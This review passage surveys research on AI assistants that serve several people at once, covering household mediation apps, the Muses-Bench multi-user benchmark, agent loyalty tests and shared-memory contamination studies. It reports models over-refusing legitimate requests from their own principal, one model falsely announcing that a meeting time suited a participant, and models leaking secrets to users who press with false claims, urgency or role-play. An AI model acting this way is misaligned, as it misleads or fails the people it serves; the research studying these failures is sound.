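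The roommate and everyone else in the scenarios were imaginary, so each participant could approve a plan for three people without anybody objecting, and none of them had to sit in the cold room afterwards. The study is reasonable evidence that people like help with a tedious sorting task, but it can't show whether three real housemates would accept the result.

Lee and colleagues say their scenarios are neither exhaustive nor highly sophisticated, and call for tests with more users and more complex preferences. To make the resolutions more consistent, they suggest adding agents that check the Planner's work, or using formal verification, which checks mathematically that a plan obeys stated rules. Verification could stop the care robot from serving Wendy before Alice, but it would be little help to Tom and Lena, who first need to agree on a rule.

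### AgoraNest serves four kinds of user with one model

AgoraNest, an app from October 2025, uses a single language model for the whole household. In *Agora-PVM*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) describe the model, Agora-4B, as one agent that holds the shared memory and the safety rules. They argue that this avoids the coordination delays and failures that occur when each person has their own agent. The developers trained it partly on conversations about counselling, elder care and education. They also generated more than 100,000 artificial examples, 70% of which involved several people asking for things at once.

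In Chandra and Navneet's example, it is 12:12 a.m. A child wants loud music, a teenager wants bright light for homework, an overstimulated family member wants quiet and dim light, and a grandparent wants everything off. AgoraNest proposes music through headphones, a warm light at 30% by the teenager's desk with the other lights off, and a 20-minute fade-out before sleep. It then displays the message "Does this work? Tap to tweak." This compromise is sensible, and it is easy to find because headphones and a desk lamp let people have different things at the same time. Compromise is harder when people have to share one thing, such as a couple sharing a pizza.

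The app adapts its answers to four groups: children, older adults, neurodivergent people (such as those with ADHD or autism) and neurotypical adults. Children get simple wording and older adults get answers without jargon. Neurodivergent users get step-by-step instructions and, by default, a short video with an animated character called Ava. This should make the assistant easier to understand, but knowing a user's group is little help in deciding whose preference should prevail, for example when two neurotypical partners, who belong to the same group, argue about dinner.

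AgoraNest also explains its decisions in a tone suited to each person. One older adult interviewed during the design work did not know why an assistant had helped a grandson with a game instead of giving a medication reminder. An explanation would at least have revealed the mistake.

An autonomy slider sets how much the app may do without asking. The version the developers tested has three positions. "Manual" leaves most decisions to people, "Assisted" shares them, and "Autonomous" lets the app act for people who are confused, lazy or tired. Chandra and Navneet instead describe a scale from 0 to 100%. Either way, the slider divides decisions between people and software, not between household members. If one partner chooses Autonomous and the other Manual, they have a new disagreement, and the developers don't explain whose setting applies.

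Most of the processing happens on the household's own equipment. To enrol a voice, the app takes five short recordings, extracts the features it needs and deletes the recordings. This limits what a company can learn, but people at home may still overhear one another's answers. One child in the interviews was embarrassed when an assistant answered their private question aloud in front of everyone. Parents also receive a report at nine each evening on their children's use of the app.

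### The workshop and the score of 4.2

The developers held a two-hour online workshop in February 2025 with three children, three older adults, three people with ADHD and three other adults from shared homes. The participants discussed conflict scenarios, tried out features in small groups and voted on what to build first. The children wanted fair turn-taking, and the other adults stressed privacy between household members.

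Some of the complaints gathered during the design work concern disputes between equals. One adult said that the assistant always answered their wife first, and suggested a log showing whom it helps first. Such a log would be useful because it could show whether she got priority, but it isn't among the app's main features. Another participant, whose sister kept changing the settings, wanted to lock them. If the sister depends on the same device, she might want a lock too.

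The developers then tested the app with 36 people: eight children aged 10 to 15, six older adults, four neurodivergent adults and 18 neurotypical users. Sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Some took place under controlled conditions and some in homes, with both scripted tasks and free use. The app averaged 4.2 out of 5 on a ten-question survey about usability and helpfulness, and scored 3.8 for ease of use.

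Half of the sample were neurotypical users and a ninth were neurodivergent adults, so the average mostly reflects people the special features were not designed for. The average also can't show whether everyone in a household was content. If three family members rate the app 5 and the fourth rates it 1.8, their average rating is 4.2.

It is unclear how many complete households used AgoraNest together. The developers say that the participants came from three families, which would mean an average of 12 people per family. That is too many for most homes, so perhaps relatives from elsewhere took part. The developers describe one test in which four members of a family typed conflicting requests at the same time, but they had told each person what kind of thing to ask for: something noisy for the child, a celebration for one adult, quiet for another, and everything switched off for the older person.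 Compromise was easy to accept because the participants had not chosen these requests themselves.

The other scores are also inconclusive. AgoraNest's developers report 76% compliance, against 70% for multi-agent systems, while *Agora-PVM* reports 94% in a comparison with individual models. The figures may come from different tests, but the developers don't explain the gap.

Their measure of fairness is the disparate-impact ratio, for which they report 0.90. It is normally calculated as

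ratio = (success rate of the worse-served group) / (success rate of the better-served group)

If older adults got a good answer to 72% of their requests and children to 80%, the ratio would be 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. A ratio of 1 means both groups got good answers equally often. The ratio can reveal an assistant that neglects older people in general, but not one that regularly favours one partner over the other.

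In a further evaluation, another language model graded the answers on eight criteria. Handling simultaneous requests counted for only 8% of the total. When the grading model returned no usable score, a simpler program assigned one, giving at least 50 out of 100 for accuracy. The developers acknowledge that this generous scoring may have hidden serious failures.

### When someone refuses, is away or insists

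Neither team tested what happens when a member of the household rejects every compromise. MAP's housemate scenario has no further step after a failed discussion, so if Tom and Lena can't agree, the flat would probably stay at the default of 70 degrees. Tom wanted that temperature anyway, so he has little reason to compromise. The alphabetical rule would settle the argument in Lena's favour, because L comes before T.

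AgoraNest might suggest 72 degrees until nine o'clock and ask whether that works. Its developers don't say whether everyone has to accept, or what the app does if somebody refuses. If the slider is set to Autonomous, it might apply the compromise anyway.

MAP should work better when someone is absent. Priya's written preferences can affect the plan while she is at work, if the Rule Retriever finds them. But whoever asks for the plan can also ask the Planner to change it, and Lee and colleagues do not mention any message to the people who are out. AgoraNest also stores preferences, but its examples of mediation involve people who all make requests at once, whereas the dinner couple spoke to the assistant five weeks apart.

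When preferences are written down, a loud voice no longer helps, but strong wording still does. Tom's "never above 70" excludes every plan that Lena would like, while "I'd prefer it warm" excludes nothing. The Planner is supposed to break no rules, so housemates who notice this may start stating mild preferences as absolute ones. AgoraNest's artificial examples record how urgent each request is, which makes sense for medicine but might teach the model to favour whoever sounds most desperate. Of the methods in the two prototypes, only alphabetical order is certain to be unaffected by how forcefully people ask.

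### An hour of use and months of living together

AgoraNest's developers write that users credited its conflict resolution with improving their family's peace of mind, and that most users felt closer to their families after using its Family Hub feature. Family Hub learns everyone's schedule and plans a daily talk of at least half an hour, a weekly film and a monthly outing. The developers add that relationships "improved rapidly".

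The only sessions the developers describe lasted an hour at most, which is too short to cover a weekly film or a monthly outing. If families used the app for longer, the developers don't report how long, or how many arguments the families had before and after. They also had no comparison group without a mediator, so some of the good feeling may have come from spending an enjoyable afternoon with researchers and a new app.

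Other researchers have used a design that could separate these effects. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) put 164 people in the role of a seller in dispute with a buyer, and compared having no mediator, an AI mediator and a human mediator. However, the buyer was an AI, so participants did not have to live with the other party afterwards.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) used a conflict between roommates to test software that prepares people for mediation. Its two experiments had 38 and 22 participants, who reported their attitudes immediately afterwards. The paper calls for future work that follows people through real negotiations. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026), whose participants used its smart-home system for about 60 minutes, also calls for longer studies.

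AgoraNest's developers acknowledge that they relied mostly on artificial and selected data, that their sample was small and demographically narrow, and that the long-term effects remain unknown. Real conflicts made up only a small part of the study because provoking them every time was neither possible nor desirable.

In a better test, researchers would leave the app in homes for several months, interview each person alone, and record whose requests the app granted. They would also study comparable households without the app to see how much would have changed anyway. Counting arguments would not be enough, because the flat would also have fewer disputes about the heating if Lena stayed cold but gave up asking for a warm living room.

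## Muses-Bench: testing models on conflicting users

MAP relies on a language model, its Planner, to detect that Tom and Lena want different temperatures. If the model is bad at this, collecting their preferences carefully won't help them. Muses-Bench tests language models for this ability. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on simulated office conversations in which several people make requests, ask for restricted information or try to arrange a meeting. They did not test Alexa+, Gemini for Home or any real household.

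### Why chat models usually see one user

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role, usually system (for the developer's instructions), user or assistant. In the sample code on Z.ai's model page *GLM-5.3*, a message consists of the role "user" and some text, with no field for the person's name. If Priya, Tom and Lena all talk to a kitchen speaker that uses this format, the developer has to put everything they say under the "user" role. The model can tell them apart only if the developer adds their names to the text.

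Developers can make the same assumption in their instructions. *MP-Bench* (2026) tests voice models in conversations among several people, but its main experiments use a prompt about responding to "whatever the user says or asks". Only a variant of the prompt, used for one comparison, mentions that there may be several speakers.

Training also tends to assume one user. Models first learn to reproduce a good answer to each prompt. They then learn from comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. The fitting maximises the average of

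log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the answer people preferred, *y*⁻ is the one they rejected and *r* is the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a chicken recipe to a lentil one as an answer to "What should we have for dinner?" The best fit gives a 0.7 probability that chicken is preferred, which puts it about 0.85 points ahead. This gap doesn't show who wanted lentils or why.

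Yang and colleagues argue that a single score of this kind makes it hard for models to represent several people with different wishes. It is still possible, because a model can read names and preferences in its prompt like any other text, and some of the models the team tested did this well.

### A formula for serving several people

Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's task as a decision problem. Without the notation for what each person knows, the assistant should find

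max*ₐ* Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* *Uᵢ*(*a*), subject to the access and precedence rules

Here *a* is an action the assistant could take, and *i* is one of the people it serves. *Uᵢ*(*a*) is the action's utility for that person, meaning how well it meets their wishes, and the weight *wᵢ* sets how much that utility counts. Σ means adding the weighted utilities for everyone, and max means choosing the action with the highest total. The assistant may choose only among actions that the rules allow.

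For the dinner couple, suppose lentils are worth 1 to the vegetarian partner and 0.3 to the other. Chicken is worth 0 to the vegetarian and 1 to the other, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 0.8 to each. If both partners have a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.65 for lentils, 0.5 for chicken and 0.8 for the restaurant, so the assistant should choose the restaurant. If the vegetarian's weight is 0.8 and the other partner's is 0.2, lentils have the highest total, at 0.86, compared with 0.8 for the restaurant.

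Rules can override these totals. A precedence rule that lets the vegetarian partner decide about meat would exclude chicken even if it had the highest total. An access rule might stop the assistant from telling the other partner about a medical reason for the diet.

The formula helps separate these parts of the problem, but someone still has to supply the utilities and rules and choose the weights. Choosing the weights is hard when the people are equals.

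### Three tests set in an office

The models did not have to calculate the weighted sum. Yang and colleagues instead built three tests whose answers they could check automatically.

The first test covers conflicting instructions. Each simulated colleague has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for an executive. If two instructions conflict, the model must follow the person with more authority. Otherwise, it should satisfy everyone. In 304 scenarios, the model decides which requests to accept from groups of two to ten people. In another 1,298, it writes a text, such as a report or computer code, that has to meet their requirements, such as answering in a particular language. Execution accuracy is the share of these requirements that the finished text meets.

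For choosing requests, the measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted requests that the model should have accepted. Recall is the share of acceptable requests that it did accept. Suppose six colleagues each make a request, and the model should accept four. It accepts five, of which three are correct:

- precision = 3 / 5 = 0.60
- recall = 3 / 4 = 0.75
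- F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

Accepting all six requests would have scored 0.80, even though two of the acceptances would have been wrong. The score therefore penalizes a model only lightly for accepting too much when most requests are acceptable.

The second test has 216 scenarios about a restricted resource, such as a file containing a password. The model receives a list of authorised people and must give them the full contents while refusing everyone else. Unauthorised people may falsely claim to have permission, say the matter is urgent or use role-play. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people the model tells nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for. A model that refused everybody would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility.

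In the third test, the model has to arrange a meeting, again in 216 scenarios. In half of them, everyone states their availability at the start, and in the rest the model has to ask. It succeeds if the time it chooses suits every required participant.

### How the 26 models scored

Scores run from 0 to 100. The average in the last row weights the five measures equally, and the medians are calculated from the published scores.

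| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choosing requests (F1) | 14.8, Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 97.3, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Execution accuracy | 29.8, Llama 3 8B | 80.1 | 93.4, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Privacy | 77.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.3 | 100.0, GPT-5.2 |
| Utility | 54.9, GPT-5 Nano | 76.5 | 97.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Meeting success | 22.9, Llama 3 70B | 50.8 | 80.1, GLM-5.3 |
| Average | 41.8, Llama 3 8B | 73.6 | 90.5, GLM-5.3 |

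GLM-5.3 is also the newest model in the benchmark whose release date is clear. Z.ai released it on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5, which came second with an average of 87.0, was released on 30 June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026). Muses-Bench also includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both from 2026. It doesn't include the GPT-6 models from the AppWorld experiment on stored passwords, even though Yang and colleagues updated their results in November.

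Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest privacy score and the highest utility score. It gave authorised people nearly everything they requested, but it also gave restricted information to unauthorised people. GPT-5.2 never revealed anything to the wrong person, but it failed to serve almost four in ten authorised people. In a home, an assistant like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would spoil more birthday surprises, and one like GPT-5.2 might refuse to tell a parent what present they had asked it to remember.

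GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility, so models don't always have to give up much of one to get the other. But even GLM-5.3 failed to arrange one in five meetings.

A model can also be good at following instructions but bad at choosing which ones to follow. Grok 3 Mini scored 88.4 for execution accuracy but only 68.2 for choosing requests. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have, and identified the full set of correct requests in only 11% of cases. A household assistant with this weakness might carry out Lena's request perfectly and ignore a compatible one from Tom.

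### When people disagree

Nearly every model met fewer requirements when people's instructions conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. GLM-5.3's fell by only three points.

These drops may overstate the effect of disagreement. To check, Yang and colleagues reran the conflict scenarios on four models, keeping only the request from one person with the highest authority. If disagreement alone had caused the drops, accuracy should have recovered. It rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3 30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o mini, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

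When given only one person's request, Sonnet 4.5 met 66.5% of the requirements from the conflict scenarios and 87.3% of those from scenarios without conflict. The requests in the conflict scenarios therefore seem to have been harder for it even apart from the conflict.

Stating the rules more clearly had mixed effects. When the researchers gave the same models a list of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3 30B, fell by 5.8 for Sonnet 4.5 and did not clearly change for the other two. If housemates put a list in the prompt of who decides about purchases and who decides about heating, they can't assume the assistant will follow it.

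Arranging meetings was harder for a different reason. When the researchers let a single organiser speak for all the participants, with the same calendars and constraints, four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often. Much of the difficulty apparently came from keeping track of separate people. A household could simplify its assistant's job in the same way by having Priya report everyone's wishes, but she would then decide how to describe what Tom and Lena want.

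Some failures could be awkward at home. A participant named Rupert said that on Wednesday he could meet only at 11:00 or 14:00. Llama 3 70B scheduled the meeting for 10:30, announced a consensus, and told Rupert that the time worked for him too. Llama 3 70B is an old model and had the worst score on this test, but a false claim of agreement is particularly harmful when some people are out of the room. For example, an assistant might tell Marek that Nadia is happy with a weekend she never accepted.

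The meeting scores also depend on which model plays the participants. The main experiment used DeepSeek V3. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-4o mini, success fell by 3 to 28 points for the three models they retested. The scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an assistant would succeed with real people.

### Longer conversations and speaker labels

Models often protected information less well as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round and then stayed there. In one case, Haiku refused an unauthorised request but later revealed the secret while still insisting that the person could not have direct access.

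GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in its first or last response, so the decline isn't inevitable. But a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep a secret, because a child who wants to know about a birthday present can ask several times, with a different excuse each time.

The presence of other people affected the models differently. When the researchers repeated these conversations with one person at a time, Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 6.6 points over the conversation, rather than the 20.2 points it fell when others were present. GPT-5.2 revealed secrets in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an unauthorised person, but in none when authorised people were there too. It also served almost all authorised people when they were alone, but about 60% in a group. The same assistant might therefore behave differently towards Tom depending on whether Lena is in the kitchen.

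Privacy and utility scores in the second test stayed roughly the same however the researchers labelled the speakers. They put the person's name before "says", before a colon, or in XML tags, which are markers that label parts of a text. A developer therefore probably doesn't need to worry much about the exact format.

Names can still matter. In the AppWorld experiment, adding names to notes greatly reduced misuse of passwords, but all three formats in Muses-Bench name the speaker, so it doesn't test what happens without names. Its names are also always right, while speaker recognition in a home can attribute Lena's words to Priya. Muses-Bench doesn't measure how much damage such errors would cause. Pooled memory causes further mistakes.

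### Authority levels that housemates don't have

The biggest limitation of Muses-Bench for homes is that it supplies rules for deciding who wins. The first test gives the model each person's authority level, and the second gives it a list of who may see the information. Two partners may have neither, and they may disagree about who should be on the list.

The published instructions for the first test cover conflicts between a person with more authority and one with less. They don't cover two people with equal authority who want incompatible things, like the dinner couple. A model could score 100 on the test and still respond poorly to the couple's conflict.

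Scheduling a meeting is closer to life in a household of equals, since the model is supposed to find a time that works for everyone. But a time that excludes any required participant counts as a failure. The success score therefore doesn't reward a fair choice when someone has to lose, which is the kind of choice Tom and Lena need about the heating.

Yang and colleagues do not test preference aggregation in general, and they call for research comparing authority-based rules with consent and negotiation. They stress that their hierarchy is an experimental setting, not a recommendation, and that real authority should come from explicit policies on ownership, delegation and consent. In a shared flat, ownership and consent can conflict, as they do with Priya's account.

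Another experiment suggests that job titles can affect how models judge authority, even when they are told to disregard them. The researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior titles and told the models that titles didn't determine authority. Three of four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, apparently because it still gave some weight to seniority. A household assistant might similarly assume that a father outranks his adult daughter, although this experiment did not test families.

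People recruited online rated the plausibility of 60 cases from the access and meeting tests at an average of 4.2 out of 5. They were rating office situations, so the scores don't show that the cases resemble arguments at home.

### Loyalty to one person against another

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies agents that are supposed to take sides. Each agent acts for one principal while talking to a counterparty, someone whose interests may conflict with the principal's. In one example, the agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but doesn't want the buyer to know that minimum. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum or gives in to pressure. It also fails if it refuses reasonable requests from the owner.

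Muses-Bench tested 13 models on 36 cases, with three sets of instructions for each case and five repetitions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs, GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 27B failed in 54% to 75%.

The three worst models failed mainly by refusing too many requests, including some from the person they were supposed to help. They rarely leaked secrets. Li and Shi tried stricter instructions and additional training, but found no version that both leaked little and refused little. They argue that the trade-off is structural. GLM-5.3's privacy and utility scores in Muses-Bench give some reason to doubt that, although the two benchmarks measure different things.

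The study has other limits. Its counterparties were language models, and the researchers didn't check whether the models that refused too often also did so in ordinary conversations with one person. Li works at Pine AI, whose agent handles phone disputes for customers, so the company has a commercial interest in this kind of loyalty.

The standard makes sense for a car sale because the buyer is not the agent's principal. It also fits a household assistant that negotiates with an oven repair service, as long as the people at home agree on what they want. It stops working when two principals disagree.

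Suppose Lena tells the assistant that she is asking for 74 degrees but would accept 71. Tom then asks the assistant for the lowest temperature she would accept. If Lena is the principal and Tom the counterparty, the assistant should keep her secret and negotiate for a warmer room. If Tom is the principal, it should help him save money by finding out how little heating she will tolerate. But both have an equal claim to its loyalty, so the same answer would count as a success for one and a failure for the other.

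The assistant can't solve this by being loyal to whoever is speaking, because it would change sides whenever someone else spoke. Li and Shi found that an agent sometimes mistook its principal for the counterparty and refused to help. This happened in nine of 12 cases designed to provoke it, but in only three when they labelled each message as coming from the principal or a third party. Such labels wouldn't settle a dispute between Tom and Lena, because both are principals.

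Their instructions also describe the counterparty as an adversarial stranger whose claims the agent can't verify. That is sensible when the counterparty is an unknown car buyer, but if a household assistant treated Tom this way whenever Lena had spoken first, he would have good reason to disconnect it.

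## Experiments on memory shared by several users

Muses-Bench tests whether a model can keep a secret within one conversation in which every speaker is correctly named. An assistant with shared memory may also have to decide whether something one person said in March should affect what it does for someone else in May.

Suppose Nadia and Marek have a young daughter, Ida, as well as their teenage son. Marek tells the kitchen speaker, "No peanuts, my daughter is allergic," and a minute later, "I dislike coriander." Two months later, while Marek is away, Nadia orders dinner for herself and the children. The assistant should keep peanuts out of the order but need not avoid coriander.

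The assistant could reveal private information, for example by reading out Marek's note about a medical appointment when Nadia asks about her week. It could apply one person's preference to another and order Nadia's soup without the coriander she likes. It could also lose track of who said what. If Nadia's mother comes to stay and asks what her daughter can eat, an assistant that stored "my daughter is allergic to peanuts" without the speaker's name may wrongly tell her that Nadia can't have them.

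Fixing one of these failures can make another problem worse. Locking Marek's notes would keep his appointment private but would also hide the peanut warning from Nadia.

### How one person's habit changes another's answer

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant can store one person's reasonable request and later spoil the result for someone else by applying it to them. They call this unintentional cross-user contamination. Earlier research had mostly looked at attackers who plant harmful memories on purpose.

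The tests used two programs that ran on the model GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, which came from two existing databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. It keeps a shared bank of past questions and the code that answered them. The other program, from a framework called MURMUR, helps people in a simulated workspace on Slack, an office chat service, and has access to everything that anyone has asked it. The researchers wrote the first user's requests, and GPT-4o played the users in the Slack tests.

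They looked at three types of contamination:

- Semantic contamination changes what a word means. One user asks about patients admitted "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. A later user means the calendar year but gets the count for the past 12 months.
- Transformation contamination changes the form of the result. One user wants a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asks how many visits another patient made and is told "nonzero" instead of 1.
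- Procedural contamination changes how the assistant works. One Slack user approves of skipping messages with links when counting activity. A later user asks for a ranking by total messages and gets one that leaves those messages out.

Something similar could happen at home if Marek, who never buys used goods, tells the assistant to skip them when it compares prices. Nadia's search for a cheap bicycle would then miss most of the cheap bicycles, and she couldn't tell from the results that the assistant had left out used ones.

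To measure contamination, the researchers ran the later user's task with the original memory and again with the first user's exchange added. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the added exchange changed the result. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly with the original memory. They wrote 34 source requests, paired each with up to three later tasks and ran every pair three times.

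The table gives the contamination rates in percent, before and after the researchers added a step that cleans each exchange before storing it.

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Transformation | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedural | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| Overall | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

The overall rates of 57% to 71% without cleaning don't estimate how often this would happen in everyday use. The researchers chose requests that would cause errors if reused, and they made the later questions resemble the earlier ones. In the hospital tests, the memory held only five entries and the agent retrieved four of them each time, so it was almost certain to retrieve the one that would cause errors. A household's memory might hold hundreds of notes. The experiment is better evidence that GPT-4o usually follows another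 user's request once it has retrieved it. Some of the percentages also rest on only three source requests, and the tests did not include newer models.

With eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers that the agent presented as correct. With MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user can at least see that something went wrong. If an assistant failed at ordering dinner, it would probably place the wrong order as if it were correct, because it can nearly always order something.

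### Cleaning a remark before storing it

The cleaning step, called Sanitized Shared Interaction, uses a language model to rewrite each exchange before it enters the shared memory. The model keeps the basic request and the facts, and removes personal preferences, formatting wishes, private definitions and ways of working. If it can't separate the two, it stores nothing.

The rewriting worked well on Slack, where the memory contained only conversation. EHRAgent also stores code, which the rewriting often left unchanged. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The rewriting removed the user's preference but kept the code. As a result, a later user who asked for the change between the first and last readings got 26 instead of −1.

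A household routine could preserve a temporary wish in the same way. If Marek has a headache and asks for a routine that sets the evening lights to 30%, deleting his remark about the headache would not change the routine.

Cleaning could also remove too much. Under its instructions, the model should keep the core task and drop clauses that reflect one user's wishes. If Marek says, "Order Thai food for Friday, no peanuts, my daughter is allergic," the core task is to order Thai food, and the model might drop the warning as a personal preference. Yang, Li and colleagues did not test this kind of case. All their source requests were ones that should not affect other people, so an assistant that remembered nothing would get a perfect score of 0% on their measure.

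They suggest that developers label stored material with the user and task it came from, check it again before using it for somebody else, and have the agent write new code instead of copying the old.

### Who said what in a long group conversation

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well memory software keeps several people's statements apart. For the test, GPT-5 wrote about 120,000 messages between imaginary colleagues in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. Each question comes from a particular member of the group, because the right answer can depend on who is asking.

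Some of the systems search the original messages. Others, which are memory systems for AI agents, extract and store facts from the messages. GPT-5 then answered each question using what the system retrieved. The table shows the highest score for each type of question.

| Type of question | Highest score (%) | System |
|---|---:|---|
| Linking facts from distant messages | 42.3 | Hindsight |
| Finding what a group decided after it changed its mind | 27.1 | HippoRAG |
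| Understanding a word that means different things to different people | 37.7 | Hindsight |
| Working out who "I" or "my" refers to | 46.9 | A-Mem, tied with a search by meaning |
| Reasoning about dates | 54.9 | Hindsight, tied with BM25 |
| Recognising that nobody mentioned the answer | 82.6 | Mem0 |

Hindsight had the best average, at 46.0%. BM25 came second with 43.2%, although it is only a keyword search. It ranks messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. BM25 beat four of the five memory systems designed for agents, including Mem0, which averaged 25.7%.

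Most errors happened before GPT-5 tried to answer. Among questions the messages could answer, the systems failed to retrieve the relevant message for 41% to 79%. GPT-5 had the right message but answered wrongly for another 7% to 24%. Yang, Lai and colleagues conclude that the systems lose information about speakers and discussions when they turn messages into stored facts.

The low scores for changed decisions point to a problem that households would also have. If Marek asks for dinner at seven and later changes his mind to eight, the assistant should replace the old time. If Marek asks for seven and Nadia asks for eight, it should remember both. A system that doesn't record who spoke can't tell these cases apart. Many memory systems were built for a single user and overwrite an older statement when a newer one contradicts it, so Nadia's preference would erase Marek's. Mem0 scored 4.7% on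 changed decisions in these tests because it instead kept outdated statements next to new ones.

Words with several meanings caused errors even when a system found the right message. One colleague used "token" to mean a piece of text, and another used it to mean a login credential. GPT-5 answered fewer than 40% of the questions about such words correctly in nearly every test where it had the right message. Families use words like this all the time, including "Mum", "my room" and "the car", so better search alone would not help Nadia's mother.

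GroupMemBench makes the systems look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that a search-based system had failed to answer. They also used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to build the memories. The conversations were invented, and the researchers used real people's messages only to check how natural they sounded, comparing them with a month of the team's own group chats. GPT-5 rated the two about equally on most measures, but it had also written the invented conversations.

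### What separate stores miss and a common pool mixes up

The simplest way to keep memories apart is to give each person a separate store, which protects secrets well. In So and colleagues' password experiment, only separate stores kept other users' logins out of the prompt altogether. They would also stop the assistant from applying Marek's dislike of coriander to Nadia's soup.

But it would also hide the allergy. Nadia could order satay for the children, and the assistant, following its access rules, would not show her the warning in Marek's store.

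The assistant could copy the warning into both stores, but then it would have to update both copies. If a doctor says that Ida must avoid all nuts and Marek corrects only his copy, Nadia's will still mention only peanuts. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in groups of software agents, where one agent updates a customer's shipping address and another keeps using the old one.

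A common pool would protect Ida, because any order for the family could draw on the warning. It would also make Marek's other notes available to everyone, much like the notes that anyone at an Alexa+ speaker can hear. Part of the difficulty is that the software often retrieves notes by how closely their meaning matches the request, which doesn't show whether the person asking may read them. If Nadia asks for a restaurant that suits a sensitive stomach, the closest match may be Marek's note about his diagnosis. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists MemLeak (Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of this type of leak between users.

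Sorting notes by category, with food shared and health private, does not settle how to treat a peanut allergy, which belongs to both categories. Keeping the allergy private as a health matter would put Ida at risk.

People also disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) includes this disagreement in a test of shared memory. Its users are invented, but the privacy labels on their personal facts come from individual answers to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, so the same type of fact can be private for one user and not for another. The researchers plant the facts where an agent might find them while doing other work, for example in a half-finished loan application. They then check whether the agent opens the file and whether the fact reaches another user's memory. The labels therefore reflect real people's judgements, but a general survey about privacy can't show what Marek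 would mind Nadia hearing.

### Labels, filters and changing permissions

Developers can put everything in one store, label each item and filter the results of every search. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, tested such a filter in a system of several software agents. Each item is labeled with the user, the agent that wrote it, the type of information, and whether it is private or shared. When an agent needs information, a central program finds possible matches, removes those the agent may not see, and adds the rest to the prompt. An item with a missing or faulty sharing label counts as private.

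Filtering at this point is safer than telling the model not to reveal notes in its prompt, because the model can't reveal a note that never reached the prompt, even if a child asks repeatedly under different pretexts.

In 450 trials with every item set to private, no item reached an agent that should not have seen it. The assistant also remained useful in the main tests, where it could draw on shared items. With GPT-4o, the filtered system averaged 4.69 out of 5 for using what it knew about the user, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary memory system. The user profiles were artificial, and another model, GPT-5.4, did most of the scoring. A person who rated 24 of the answers came within one point of GPT-5.4's score on 83% of them.

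The privacy rule separates agents from each other, but the same agent may serve several people, and keeping their information separate then depends on identifying the user correctly. If a request arrives without a user's identifier, the system uses the one from the most recent session. If a kitchen speaker failed to recognise Nadia just after Marek had spoken, the system would treat her as Marek and could give her his information, even if every label was correct.

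Permissions may also need to change. Collaborative Memory (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a method for sharing memory under access rules that can change over time. According to Lum and Zhang, it records where each memory came from and represents permissions as a bipartite graph, which has two sets of points and lines only between one set and the other. In a home, the two sets could be people and stored notes, and a line would mean that a person may use a note. When a new babysitter starts, Nadia could add a line between the babysitter and the allergy note without revealing anything else, then remove it when the babysitter leaves.

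Removing the line might not remove everything the assistant had made from the note. If it had used the allergy to write a weekly menu with the comment "safe for Ida", the babysitter might still be able to get the menu. Lin and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that develops memory software, point out that access rules also have to cover information derived from other records.

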